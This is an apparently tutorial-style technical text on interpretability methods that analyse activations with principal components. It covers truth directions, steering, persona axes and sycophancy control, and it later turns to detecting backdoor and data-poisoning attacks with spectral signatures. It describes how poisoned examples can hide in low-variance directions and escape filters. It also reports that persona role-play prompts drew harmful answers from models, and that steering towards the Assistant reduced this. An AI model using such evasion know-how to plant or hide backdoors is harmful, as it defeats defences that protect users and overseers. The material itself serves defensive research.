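They checked this guess by projecting each model's average activation in its normal role onto the first ten components. With the characters' positions scaled from 0 to 1, this activation was 0.03 from the edge on PC1, but 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearest edge on the other nine. The characters' positions on PC1 also correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. The later components were less reproducible. PC2 had a correlation of 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 with Gemma, and Gemma's PC3 was almost unrelated to PC3 in the other two models. Only PC1 therefore supports a single label for all three models. That label needs further tests, because the characters' responses also differ in style and vocabulary, which could explain part of PC1.

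### Word length in place of meaning

A nuisance variable can hide the structure an analyst is looking for. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, searched for relations between words that appear as parallel differences. If a model represents "capital of" as a direction, the step from Austria to Vienna should be roughly parallel to the step from Switzerland to Bern. In layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, such steps were usually far from parallel. The first principal component there mainly tracked word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words.

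Li and colleagues removed the distracting directions with linear discriminant analysis (LDA). Whereas PCA maximises the total variance along a direction w, LDA maximises

wᵀBw / wᵀWw,

where B is the covariance between groups and W the covariance within them. The groups here are word pairs that share a relation. Word length varies a lot within each group, so LDA gives it little weight however much variance it has. After this step, the differences for each relation formed much tighter clusters, and the quadrilaterals looked more like parallelograms.

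This suggests that the relations were already present in directions with less variance. However, LDA uses the relation labels, so it will tighten the clusters somewhat in any data it is fitted to. Word pairs left out of the fit provide a fairer test. Li and colleagues also found distractors they could not link to any clear property of the words, so a list of nuisance variables will not catch every distractor.

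### Contrast pairs and planted distractors

Comparing nearly identical inputs is a more careful way to control nuisance variables. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) did this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* to find a direction for truth. They took a yes-or-no question, such as whether cats are mammals, and wrote one version that ended in "Yes" and one that ended in "No". They recorded the model's activation for each version, subtracted the average activation for versions with the same ending, and took the difference between the two results. The topic of the question largely cancels, and subtracting the averages removes the constant effect of the word "Yes" or "No". The remaining difference should depend mostly on which answer is true.

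Let sᵢ be 1 if "Yes" is the true answer to question i and −1 if "No" is. If truth shifts the activations along a direction a, the differences contain the term sᵢa, whose variance is

4q(1 − q)|a|²,

where q is the proportion of questions with the answer "Yes". This variance is greatest when the two answers are equally common. If 90% of the answers were "Yes", it would fall to 36% of its maximum, and truth could drop out of the first component although the model represented it just as strongly. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets.

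Classifying each question by the sign of its score on the first component gave an average accuracy of 70.1% across ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained on the correct labels. A sixth model was left out of the averages because it had already been trained on most of the datasets. The component's sign is arbitrary, so it was chosen to give the higher accuracy on the test set. This choice raises accuracy only slightly, since a coin toss would score about 52% on 400 questions under the same rule.

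The paper's main method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), averaged 71.2% accuracy. It looks for a direction that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one. Its small advantage over the first component suggests that most of the accuracy comes from the contrast pairs.

The label "truth" fits the component only if truth is the largest remaining difference between the pairs. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes this as an implicit assumption of the method, because subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, but the second most prominent need not be knowledge.

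Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, tested the assumption by adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts that asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The first component then predicted the added word with high accuracy, but its accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. The reviews still formed visible groups in a plot of the first three components, so the information was present but less prominent.

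At first sight, the random word should cancel, because both versions of a prompt contain the same one. A shift caused by "Banana" alone does cancel. What survives is an interaction, meaning that "positive" and "negative" shift the activations differently when "Banana" follows than when "Shed" does. If hᵢ is 1 for one word and −1 for the other, the differences become

sᵢa + hᵢb + noise,

where b is the direction of this interaction. When a and b are at right angles and the noise is equal in all directions, the first component follows the longer of the two. A small change in the prompt that makes b slightly longer than a can therefore switch the component from one meaning to the other.

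A more realistic distractor had the same effect. Farquhar and colleagues inserted a sentence giving a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, and the first component predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. The component may represent Alice's beliefs, but they point out that it may only register whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", occurs twice or each occurs once. Both explanations lead to the same predictions here, because if a repeated word shifts the activation one way and a mismatch shifts it the other, the difference within each pair changes sign with Alice's opinion. One could distinguish them by giving her opinion in other words, such as "Alice loved it".

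A distractor does not always determine what the first component encodes. In another experiment, Alice answered example questions correctly except when the topic was a company. The first component still classified the companies accurately, although almost half of the CCS runs matched Alice's answers. In T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, the distractor's effect became clear only when the opinion was more emphatic and repetitive. Ordinary changes to a prompt can also matter. In Chinchilla, adding an instruction to interpret each question literally clearly improved the first component's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

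Planting a distractor is also a useful check on other labels. If adding something small and irrelevant to the inputs changes what the first component predicts, the label describes the original dataset better than it describes the model.

### Simple features take more variance

Even without distractors, variance is a poor guide to importance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output two independent features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and each feature determined exactly one output, so the two were equally important for the task.

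The easy feature nevertheless took up far more of the variance in the last hidden layer. In a plot of the first two components, the inputs formed two clusters that depended only on the easy feature, so an analyst could mistakenly conclude that the network computed nothing else. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only these two components, the network's accuracy on the easy feature stayed perfect, but its accuracy on the hard one was at chance until they kept at least four. Removing the leading components instead reduced accuracy on the easy feature more than on the hard one. Adding more easy features to the task pushed the hard one into even later components.

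One cause of the gap is the order in which the network learns the features. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap, though the easy feature still explained more variance. Another cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways, using different combinations of its inputs. When Lampinen and colleagues counted the variance from every pattern of the four relevant inputs, and also trained on the hard feature first, the gap disappeared. The easy feature also had an advantage before training, since a linear classifier could read it from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy.

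Features present in 10% of the training inputs also took up less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that common features receive more training updates and so are learned earlier. Part of the difference follows from the formula given earlier for massive activations, p(1 − p)m². The same shift m adds a variance of 0.25m² for the common feature and only 0.09m² for the rare one. Rare but important behaviour is therefore easy to miss in the leading components, even if the model represents it as strongly as anything else.

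Interventions confirmed that the network used both features. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the difference between the activations predicted with and without a feature, and added multiples of it to the hidden layer. They could reverse all the network's answers about one feature without affecting its answers about the other, unless the change was extremely large. Reversing the answers took a smaller change for the hard feature than for the easy one, so the output was more sensitive along the direction with less variance.

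The bias has exceptions. In image classifiers with residual connections, an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour when each image contained one object, although the classifiers learned colour first. In small networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, the Adam optimiser could slightly reverse the bias by the end of training. *Representation biases* (2025) reports that other researchers have observed similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data, so it is safest to assume that a component may be leading because the feature it encodes is simple, common or learned early.

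### Waves and circles

Plots of principal components often contain curves, spirals or circles. Smooth or ordered data produce many of these shapes automatically, even though they look too regular to be accidental.

Take a model's activations for the seven days of the week. Suppose the similarity is 1 between a day and itself, 0.5 between neighbours, 0.2 for days two apart and 0.1 for days three apart. Sunday and Monday count as neighbours, so the days form a ring. Because similarity depends only on distance round the ring, every eigenvector can be a wave. If day d has the value cos(2πkd/7), its two neighbours at distance m add up to

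cos(2πk(d + m)/7) + cos(2πk(d − m)/7) = 2cos(2πkm/7) · cos(2πkd/7).

The similarity matrix therefore multiplies the whole wave by

1 + 2[0.5cos(2πk/7) + 0.2cos(4πk/7) + 0.1cos(6πk/7)],

which is its eigenvalue. The same holds for the matching sine wave, so each eigenvalue after the constant one occurs twice.

| Waves per week | Eigenvalue | Eigenvectors | Share of the total without the constant |
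|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 2.600 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 1.354 | 2 | 62% |
| 2 | 0.542 | 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.304 | 2 | 14% |

Centring removes the constant, so the first two components are the cosine and sine waves that complete one cycle per week. Plotting one against the other spaces the seven days equally around a circle.

The circle shows that some pairs of days are more similar than others. If all pairs of different days were equally similar, the last six eigenvalues would be equal, and any two of them would have only a 33% share of their total. The calendar order would also rarely arise by chance, because there are 360 ways to arrange seven days round a circle, ignoring the starting point and direction. We can conclude that nearby days have similar activations and that the similarity continues from Sunday to Monday.

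This evidence doesn't show that the model uses the circle to reason about dates. Nearby days may occur in similar sentences, in which case a table of word counts could produce the same picture. One test is to rotate the activation for Monday by three sevenths of a turn within the plane of the circle, leave everything else unchanged, and prompt the model for the next day. If the model outputs "Friday", as it would for Thursday, and changes of the same size in other planes don't have this effect, the circle plays a part in the calculation. The test works even though the two eigenvalues are equal, because it depends only on the plane, not the individual eigenvectors.

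Data with a beginning and an end produce waves too. In a random walk, each position equals the previous one plus an independent random step. If the walk is long and has many dimensions, its scores on component k follow the curve cos(kπt), where t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and the component's share of the variance is 6/(π²k²). The first three components have shares of about 61%, 15% and 7%. PC1 moves steadily from one side to the other, which looks like a trend. PC2 goes out and comes back, which looks like a change at the halfway point. Since cos(2πt) = 2cos²(πt) − 1, plotting PC2 against PC1 gives a smooth arch. An analyst could easily read stages of development into this shape, although every step was random.

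*From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues, 2024) reviews several warnings that PCA can produce oscillations from data that do not oscillate, including those by Novembre and Stephens (2008) and Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018). Shinn (2023) described these "phantom oscillations", which can come from noise, from smoothness over time or space, or from small shifts between observations. Each component typically has its own frequency, and components with lower frequencies explain more variance.

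Activations of successive tokens, checkpoints from one training run and embeddings of consecutive numbers all have a natural order, so they can produce such waves. One remedy is to compare the results with the null model with shifted coordinates described earlier, which also produces the waves that come from smoothness alone.

### Keeping, removing and adding components

Interventions fall into three main types. In the table, V is a matrix whose columns are the first k components, v is a single unit-length component, and α sets the strength of the intervention.

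| Test | New activation | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first k components | μ + VVᵀ(x − μ) | whether these components are enough for the task |
| Remove one component | x − vvᵀ(x − μ) | whether the model needs variation along it |
| Add one component (steering) | x + αv | whether moving along it changes behaviour as the label predicts |

All three tests need comparisons with random directions, matched by size as well as number, as with the removal of singular values. Ten random directions in a 768-dimensional space contain about 1.3% of the variance on average, while ten leading components may contain most of it. For the first test, a stricter comparison uses a larger set of later components with the same total variance. For the second, the random changes need to be rescaled to the size of the change from removing PC1.

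The minimum control for steering is a random vector of the same length as αv. However, this vector may point mostly in directions that real activations rarely take, and those directions may have little effect on the model's output. A better control is the difference between the activations of two randomly chosen inputs, rescaled to the same length.

Kitouni and colleagues used several such tests on networks that predict properties of atomic nuclei, such as binding energy, from the numbers of protons and neutrons. Each number has its own learned embedding, so the network has to learn from the data that 50 lies between 49 and 51. In the first three components of the trained embeddings, the numbers followed a helix. A similar helix appeared when the network was trained on data generated by a standard physical formula instead of real measurements.

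A sequence of numbers can produce phantom waves. Kitouni and colleagues argue that their components contain more than such waves, because they also separate even numbers from odd ones. Smoothness makes neighbouring numbers similar, so it cannot explain this split. The physical formula, however, contains a particle-pairing term that depends on whether the numbers of particles are even or odd.

Kitouni and colleagues then kept only the first k components at various layers and passed the result through the rest of the network. Relatively few components recovered most of the accuracy. This shows that the leading subspace contains most of the information the network needs, but not that any single component has a meaning.

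Changing the helix gave more specific evidence. Stretching it along its axis shifted all the predicted binding energies by a constant amount, much as the formula's volume term does. Increasing its radius sharpened the downward curves in the predictions, which the researchers connect with a penalty for unequal numbers of protons and neutrons. The shape therefore affects the output in ways that match known physics. However, the researchers chose the part of the plot that looked most like a helix before fitting one to it.

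In an earlier example that Kitouni and colleagues retell, a network trained on modular addition, where sums wrap around as on a clock, had arranged the numbers in a circle. Feeding points from the plane of the circle back into the network revealed its complete method of calculation, which a plot of the circle alone could not show. The network averages the two numbers' positions and gives the answer for the slice of the plane in which the average falls.

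Keeping only the leading components can also make the others look unimportant when they are not. Friedman and colleagues (2023), cited by Lampinen and colleagues, found that keeping only the top components of a transformer's keys and queries preserved its accuracy on familiar data but not on harder test sets. Lampinen and colleagues' own results suggest that this may happen because the features needed for hard cases have little variance. The test is therefore worth repeating on difficult and unusual inputs before calling the other components unimportant.

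### Steering with a component or a difference of means

If the analyst can already label some inputs, a supervised direction offers an obvious comparison. The simplest one subtracts the average activation of one group from that of the other. For two groups whose means differ by Δ, with a fraction q of inputs in the first, the earlier split of the covariance matrix becomes

q(1 − q)ΔΔᵀ + Σ_within.

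PC1 points along Δ only if the first term dominates. Suppose the groups are equally large, Δ has a length of 2, and an unrelated property adds a variance of 4 at right angles to Δ. The difference between the groups adds a variance of only 1, so PC1 points along the unrelated property's direction, while the difference of means is still Δ.

The two directions can also nearly coincide. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared questions that require reasoning with ones that require recalling facts, and found that the first component captured most of the difference between the group means. But a difference of means has its own weakness, because it includes everything that differs between the groups. For example, arithmetic problems contain more numbers than questions about celebrities. Hong and colleagues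 partly addressed this by checking that the direction separated the two kinds of question across subjects, languages and question formats.

A leading component and the supervised direction it is compared with should come from the same activations. For this reason, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) applies logistic regression and a difference of means to contrast pairs. A supervised method fitted to activations from ordinary prompts would not be comparable with Burns and colleagues' first component.

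Lu and colleagues compared the Assistant component (PC1) with a second direction, the Assistant Axis, which they computed by subtracting the average activation of the fully role-played characters from that of the normal Assistant. The cosine between the two directions was above 0.71 in the middle layer of all three models. The researchers then steered the models by adding multiples of the Assistant Axis to the residual stream at every token.

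In one test, the models played roles such as lawyer or debugger and then answered questions such as "Who are you?". Unsteered models usually still identified themselves as AI systems. Steering away from the Assistant made them more likely to claim a human or other non-Assistant identity, and stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. In another test, the models were prompted to adopt characters who would help with harmful requests. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, and steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced this rate. Most of the new answers still addressed the question but gave harmless advice, so the rate did not fall mainly because the models refused or stopped working properly.

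Steering with PC1 gave similar results in both tests. This supports the label, but it also shows that steering is an imprecise test of direction. A cosine of 0.71 is an angle of about 45°, so two quite different vectors can produce much the same change in behaviour. The experiments therefore support a range of directions related to the Assistant rather than one exact axis.

The two directions differed more in a test called activation capping. For a direction v of length 1, capping replaces an activation h with

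h − v · min(vᵀh − τ, 0),

so it does nothing if the score vᵀh is above a threshold τ, and otherwise raises the score to τ. With a threshold of 5, for instance, a score of 8 stays the same and a score of 3 becomes 5. Capping along the Assistant Axis cut harmful responses by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their overall performance on four benchmarks. Capping along PC1 reduced harmful responses less.

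PC1 also failed to reproduce in one model, Llama 3.1 70B. Unlike in Llama 3.3 70B, the normal Assistant did not lie at one end of PC1, and steering with it gave ambiguous results. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend the difference of means for other models. PCA helped them discover the contrast, but once they could label examples of it, those examples gave a more reliable direction.

### Scaling a whole subspace

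Some behaviours may need more than one direction. In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to control how readily a model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion. They built 200 pairs of multiple-choice prompts that contained a user's opinion and ended in "Answer: (A)". Option A was the user's answer in one prompt of each pair, and the answer the model had given before seeing any opinion in the other. They took the differences in activation between the two prompts in each pair, subtracted the average difference, and kept the first 100 principal components, or 150 in Gemma.

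During generation, they subtracted the average difference from each activation, multiplied the part of the result inside this subspace by β² and the rest by β, and then added the average difference back. Values of β above 1 made the models more honest, and values below 1 made them more sycophantic. Across three models and three datasets, the average rank correlation between β and the intended behaviour was 0.92, where 1 would mean that every increase in β had the intended effect. The standard supervised method, which adds a multiple of the average difference, had an average correlation of −0.12.

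The supervised method did poorly partly because the steering strength was too high. On one dataset, Gemma gave honest answers 75.9% of the time at a strength of 80, 74.1% at 120 and 0.9% at 180. At 180, 54% of its responses were neither honest nor sycophantic, which suggests that the model had largely stopped working. A steering study should therefore report results across the whole range of strengths, including the number of unusable responses, because a single setting could make the same direction look excellent or useless.

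It is less clear that the 100 components represent sycophancy. Subtracting the average difference removes the general contrast between sycophantic and honest answers, so the components describe how the pairs vary around that average. Much of that variation may come from the topics of the questions. After centring, 200 differences can span at most 199 dimensions, so 100 components cover about half of the dimensions the data could span. The scaling also doesn't inherently favour honesty, because it enlarges both positive and negative scores. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the intervention by its observed effect and make no claim about the mechanism.

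They also varied the layer, the number of components, the parts they scaled and the powers of β, and no variant had a rank correlation above 0.48, so the particular combination matters for control. Showing that the components themselves encode sycophancy would require the same scaling to work better in this subspace than in random subspaces of equal size and variance, and than in a subspace computed from prompts that differ only in topic.

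## Reading similarity matrices between inputs

Starting from the inputs' scores is sometimes easier than starting from a direction in activation space, for example when you want to know which inputs a network treats alike. These scores come from the similarity matrix.

### Converting between the two matrices

Let X be a table with one row per input and one column per activation coordinate. If v is a unit eigenvector of the second-moment matrix XᵀX (leaving out the division by the number of inputs) and its eigenvalue λ is not zero, then

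XXᵀ(Xv) = X(XᵀXv) = λ(Xv).

The vector Xv is therefore an eigenvector of the similarity matrix XXᵀ with the same eigenvalue. Xv has length √λ, so the unit eigenvector is u = Xv/√λ. The same argument in reverse gives v = Xᵀu/√λ. Each entry of u scores one input and, up to scale, v is the sum of the activation vectors weighted by those scores.

For example, take three inputs with activations (2, 1), (−1, −2) and (−1, 1). XᵀX has rows (6, 3) and (3, 6), eigenvalues 9 and 3, and leading eigenvector (1, 1)/√2. XXᵀ has rows (5, −4, −1), (−4, 5, −1) and (−1, −1, 2), eigenvalues 9, 3 and 0, and leading eigenvector (1, −1, 0)/√2. The entries of this second eigenvector are the inputs' scores, which are opposite for the first two inputs and zero for the third. Subtracting the second activation vector from the first gives (3, 3), which has the same direction as the leading eigenvector of XᵀX.

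The activations in this example are already centred. Without centring, a large mean can dominate the similarity matrix, as it does the second-moment matrix, and the leading eigenvector then gives every input nearly the same score. The similarity matrix can also be centred without the activations, by subtracting from each entry its row mean and column mean and adding the mean of the whole matrix. The result equals the matrix of inner products between centred activations.

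Cosine similarity divides each activation vector by its length before taking dot products. A cosine matrix therefore shares its non-zero eigenvalues with the second-moment matrix of the unit-length vectors, not with that of the original activations.

The Gaussian kernel, exp(−|xᵢ − xⱼ|²/2h²), equals an inner product between transformed inputs with infinitely many coordinates. The eigenvectors of its similarity matrix still score the inputs, but there is usually no single direction in activation space to remove or steer along. If the width h is very small, each input resembles only itself and the eigenvalues are all nearly equal, while a very large h makes all inputs look alike.

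### Segmenting objects in images

Similarity matrices are especially informative in vision transformers, which divide an image into small square patches and treat each patch as a token. Melas-Kyriazi, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Spectral Methods*, used them to locate objects without any labelled examples. Their network, DINO, had learned from unlabelled images. For each image, they proceeded as follows:

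1. Take each patch's key vector from the last attention layer and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute the inner product for every pair of patches, replace negative values with zero, and add a measure of similarity in colour and position. The result is a matrix W.
3. Let D be the diagonal matrix of W's row sums, and compute the normalised graph Laplacian, L = D^(−1/2)(D − W)D^(−1/2).
4. Take the eigenvector of L with the smallest non-zero eigenvalue, and split the patches by the sign of their scores.
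5. Draw a box around the smaller region, which is more likely to be the object.

The reason for using a small eigenvalue is easiest to see in the simpler Laplacian D − W, which satisfies

xᵀ(D − W)x = Σ w(a, b)(x(a) − x(b))²,

where the sum runs over pairs of patches and w(a, b) is their similarity. This is small when similar patches have similar scores. Suppose two patches show a dog and two show grass, with a similarity of 0.9 within each pair and 0.1 between pairs. Scoring the dog patches ½ and the grass patches −½ gives 0.4. Separating the two dog patches from each other, and likewise the two grass patches, gives 2.0. The normalised Laplacian equals I − D^(−1/2)WD^(−1/2), so its smallest eigenvalues correspond to the largest ones of a rescaled similarity matrix. The very largest depends only on the row sums, so the useful eigenvector is the next one.

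Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022) introduced a similar method, TokenCut, in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut*. They set the connection between two patches to 1 if their cosine similarity is at least 0.2, and to almost zero otherwise. They then split the patches at the average score and choose the side containing the patch with the largest absolute score. The table gives the percentage of images in which the predicted box matched a labelled object, meaning that the area shared by the two boxes was more than half of the area they covered together. LOST, an earlier method, grows a region from a starting patch.

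| Method | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO-20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO's attention map | 45.8 | 46.2 | 42.1 |
| LOST | 61.9 | 64.0 | 50.7 |
| Deep spectral methods | 62.7 | 66.4 | 52.2 |
| TokenCut | 68.8 | 72.1 | 58.8 |

These were leading results in 2022. A later version, *TokenCut* (2022), extended the method to video.

The result depends on how the similarity matrix is built. With the same small DINO network and type of key vectors as TokenCut, and no colour information, the deep spectral method scored 61.6% on VOC 2007, compared with TokenCut's 68.8%. The gap must come from how the two methods build the graph and choose the region. The choice of vectors matters even more. Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues found that replacing keys with queries reduced the score from 61.6% to 33.1%, and taking keys from the fourth of the 12 layers reduced it to 28.2%. Colour similarity alone scored 24.2%, so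 most of the success comes from what the network learned.

The eigenvector marks the region that separates most easily from the rest of the image, which is not always an object. If a picture has a border or frame, the first informative eigenvector nearly always picks it out. It can also mark a group of people as one object, though later eigenvectors often separate the individuals. It therefore helps to look at several eigenvectors and test the chosen rule on some labelled images.

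### Word embeddings and co-occurrence

Sometimes a similarity matrix computed from the training data can predict what a model will learn. The algorithm word2vec gives each word a vector, called an embedding, using only how often words appear near one another. *The Spectral Underpinning of word2vec* (2020) showed that, as long as the embeddings are small, a leading eigenvector of a matrix derived from the text describes the result well. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) recounts a more precise result from 2025, in which Karkada and colleagues showed that such algorithms learn the top eigenvectors of

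Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)),

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur together and Pᵢ is the frequency of word i. The entry is zero if the words are independent. It approximates log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ), a standard measure of association. For two words that occur together twice as often as chance predicts, M gives 0.67 and the logarithm 0.69. The approximation is worse for strong associations. At ten times the chance rate, the values are 1.64 and 2.30.

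A d-dimensional embedding uses the top d eigenvectors, provided their eigenvalues are positive. Training determines the embeddings only up to a rotation, so the analyst must compute the eigenvectors of the similarities between them instead of reading individual coordinates.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses this result to explain why embeddings reflect hierarchies of meaning. It assumes that words occur together less often, on average, the further apart they are in a tree of concepts. Suppose "cat", "dog", "car" and "bus" each have a value of 1 with themselves, 0.5 with the other word in their category and 0.1 with the words in the other category. The eigenvalues are 1.7 for the constant vector, 1.3 for animals against vehicles, and 0.5 for both "cat" against "dog" and "car" against "bus". A two-dimensional embedding therefore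 gives "cat" and "dog" identical vectors, which only further dimensions can separate. The analysis ignores how individual word pairs deviate from the average, so it explains the broad pattern better than the details.

Analogies such as "France is to Paris as Japan is to Tokyo" can have a similar origin. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) studies a model in which words have several independent attributes. When the associations are weak, the leading eigenvectors of Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ encode single attributes and later ones encode products of attributes. For these four words, suppose the ratio is (1 ± 0.6)(1 ± 0.4). The first sign is plus if the two words belong to the same country, and the second is plus if both are countries or both are capitals. The eigenvalues are then 4 for the constant vector, 2.4 for the contrast between French and Japanese words, 1.6 for the contrast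 between countries and capitals, and 0.96 for the product of these two contrasts.

With only the first three eigenvectors, Paris − France + Japan equals Tokyo exactly. The fourth has one sign for France and Tokyo and the opposite sign for Paris and Japan, so including it breaks the analogy. Taking logarithms turns the product of the two factors into a sum and removes the fourth eigenvector. Whether an analogy holds can therefore depend on which measure of association the analyst uses and how many eigenvectors they keep.

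*Symmetry in language statistics* extends the argument to continuous variables. If such a variable drives the co-occurrences, a linear function can recover it from the embeddings. This is relevant to circular patterns such as the days of the week.

The theory suggests a null model for larger networks. One can compute M from the training text and compare its leading eigenvectors with those of the network's word similarities. If they match, simple counts can explain the pattern. A transformer also uses word order and context, so structure that the counts don't explain is better evidence that it has learned something beyond them.

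### Finding poisoned training examples

Leading eigenvectors can also reveal tampering with the training data. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a few training images with a small mark, such as one coloured pixel, and labels them all as a target class. The trained network classifies ordinary images normally but assigns marked images to the target class.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a way to find the poisoned images. They train the network, collect the activations for one class, subtract their mean and square each image's score on the leading component. They then remove the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned ones, and retrain. Image i's squared score is λuᵢ², where λ and u are the leading eigenvalue and eigenvector of the class's centred similarity matrix, so ranking the images by uᵢ² gives the same order.

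If a fraction ε of the class is poisoned and the poisoned and clean means differ by Δ, the difference adds ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ to the covariance. When Δ is large, this term turns the leading eigenvector towards Δ. Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate nearly all the poisoned images if |Δ|² ≥ 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper bound on each group's variance in any direction. This condition requires the means to be at least about 11σ apart when 5% of the class is poisoned, and about 24σ apart at 1%. It is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can also work with smaller differences.

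They tested it on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. Adding poisoned images of planes to the bird class raised the leading singular value from 1,194 to 1,613, but the second only from 1,116 to 1,207. Before removal, the attacks succeeded on 74% to nearly 100% of marked test images. After removal and retraining, the rate was at most 8.3%, close to that of a network trained on clean data. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into one more varied class. It failed on raw pixels, which suggests that the network amplifies the mark because the mark predicts the label so well.

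A high score alone does not prove tampering. The method removes images from every class, including classes with no poisoned images, and even if it catches every poisoned image, a third of those it removes from the target class are clean. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) points out that the scores identify images that are unusual for their class, not the planted mark itself. The analyst still has to look for a mark these images share, then add it to clean images and check whether the network's predictions change.

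### Poison in a low-variance direction

The leading component misses poisoned examples when clean data vary more in some other direction. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) reports this for most of the attacks it tested. In one attack on CIFAR-10, when there were between 64 and 256 poisoned images, filtering by this component removed clean images instead, and the backdoor worked better after retraining than with no defence.

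Suppose clean activations have a variance of 25 along one axis and 1 along another. If 2% of the examples are poisoned and shifted by 20 along the second axis, the shift adds 0.02 × 0.98 × 400 = 7.84, which brings the variance along that axis to 8.84. The leading component still lies along the first axis, where the poisoned examples look normal.

Hayase and colleagues solve this by whitening the activations with the covariance of the clean data. In the example, this reduces the variance along the first axis to 1 but leaves 8.84 along the second, so the poisoned examples now determine the leading component. Full whitening with the covariance of all the data would again leave no leading component. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) proves that ordinary whitening can fail in this way.

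The clean examples are unknown, so SPECTRE estimates their mean and covariance with robust statistics, which limit the influence of a small corrupted group. The guarantee for these estimates assumes Gaussian data. With 4,096 coordinates, it also needs far more samples than a CIFAR-10 class contains, so SPECTRE first keeps only the top k components. If k is too small, this step may discard the poisoned direction, and if k is too large, the robust estimate becomes unreliable. In one case, keeping 60 components made the defence fail completely.

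SPECTRE then scores each whitened activation h by hᵀQh, where Q gives more weight to directions with more variance, and a parameter α sets how much more. With α = 0, the score is proportional to the squared length of h, and as α grows, it approaches the squared projection of h onto the leading component. This approach comes from *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019), which notes that scoring by the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues works best when many outliers lie along them. The table shows how many poisoned images remained after removal when the attacker divided them among one, two or three marked pixels.

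| Attack | Poisoned images | Left using squared length | Left using α = 4 | Left using leading component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| Two pixels | 250 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| Three pixels | 62 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

Whitening alone is therefore not enough, since the leading component still missed 118 of 500 images in the simplest attack.

Results also vary with the layer. *FLARE* (2024) plotted activations from several layers of poisoned image classifiers. For one attack, clean and poisoned examples separated in layers 6 and 10 but much less in deeper layers. For another attack, they hardly separated in most layers. An analyst who checks only one layer can easily miss the poisoned examples.

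The best number of eigenvectors is also hard to choose in advance. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 versions of the defence on models that summarise computer code. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 97.8% of the time after defences with one to three eigenvectors, but 10.8% after those with ten or more. At 5% and 10% poisoning, fewer eigenvectors seemed slightly better, but the differences were well within the margins of error. The advantage of more eigenvectors did not carry over fully to a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, where an attack that always inserted the same code succeeded every time, even with 50 eigenvectors and 1% poisoning.

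Le and colleagues also found that the share of poisoned examples removed was a poor predictor of whether the backdoor survived (rank correlation 0.31). The share of the remaining data that was clean was a better predictor (0.76). This makes sense because a few remaining poisoned examples can be enough to install a backdoor. The decisive check is to retrain on the filtered data and try the attack again, but the analyst must know or guess the trigger to do this.

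### Cosines determined by a few coordinates

A few coordinates with extreme values can determine cosine similarity almost by themselves. The cosine between vectors x and y is a sum over coordinates, in which coordinate i contributes

xᵢyᵢ / (|x||y|).

Suppose two unrelated tokens both have a value of 50 in one coordinate and values of typical size 1, with random signs, in the other 767. Their cosine is then about 2,500/3,267, or 0.77, and almost all of it comes from the one large coordinate.

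In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) computed these contributions for half a million random pairs of tokens in each of four transformer language models. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed at least 99% of the average cosine. A high average can be harmless when comparing pairs, because a coordinate that adds the same amount to every cosine doesn't change their ranking. They therefore also removed the largest contributors, recomputed the cosines, and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the recomputed ones explained (r²).

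| Model and layer | r² after removing one coordinate | r² after removing three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| word2vec | 1.00 | 0.99 |

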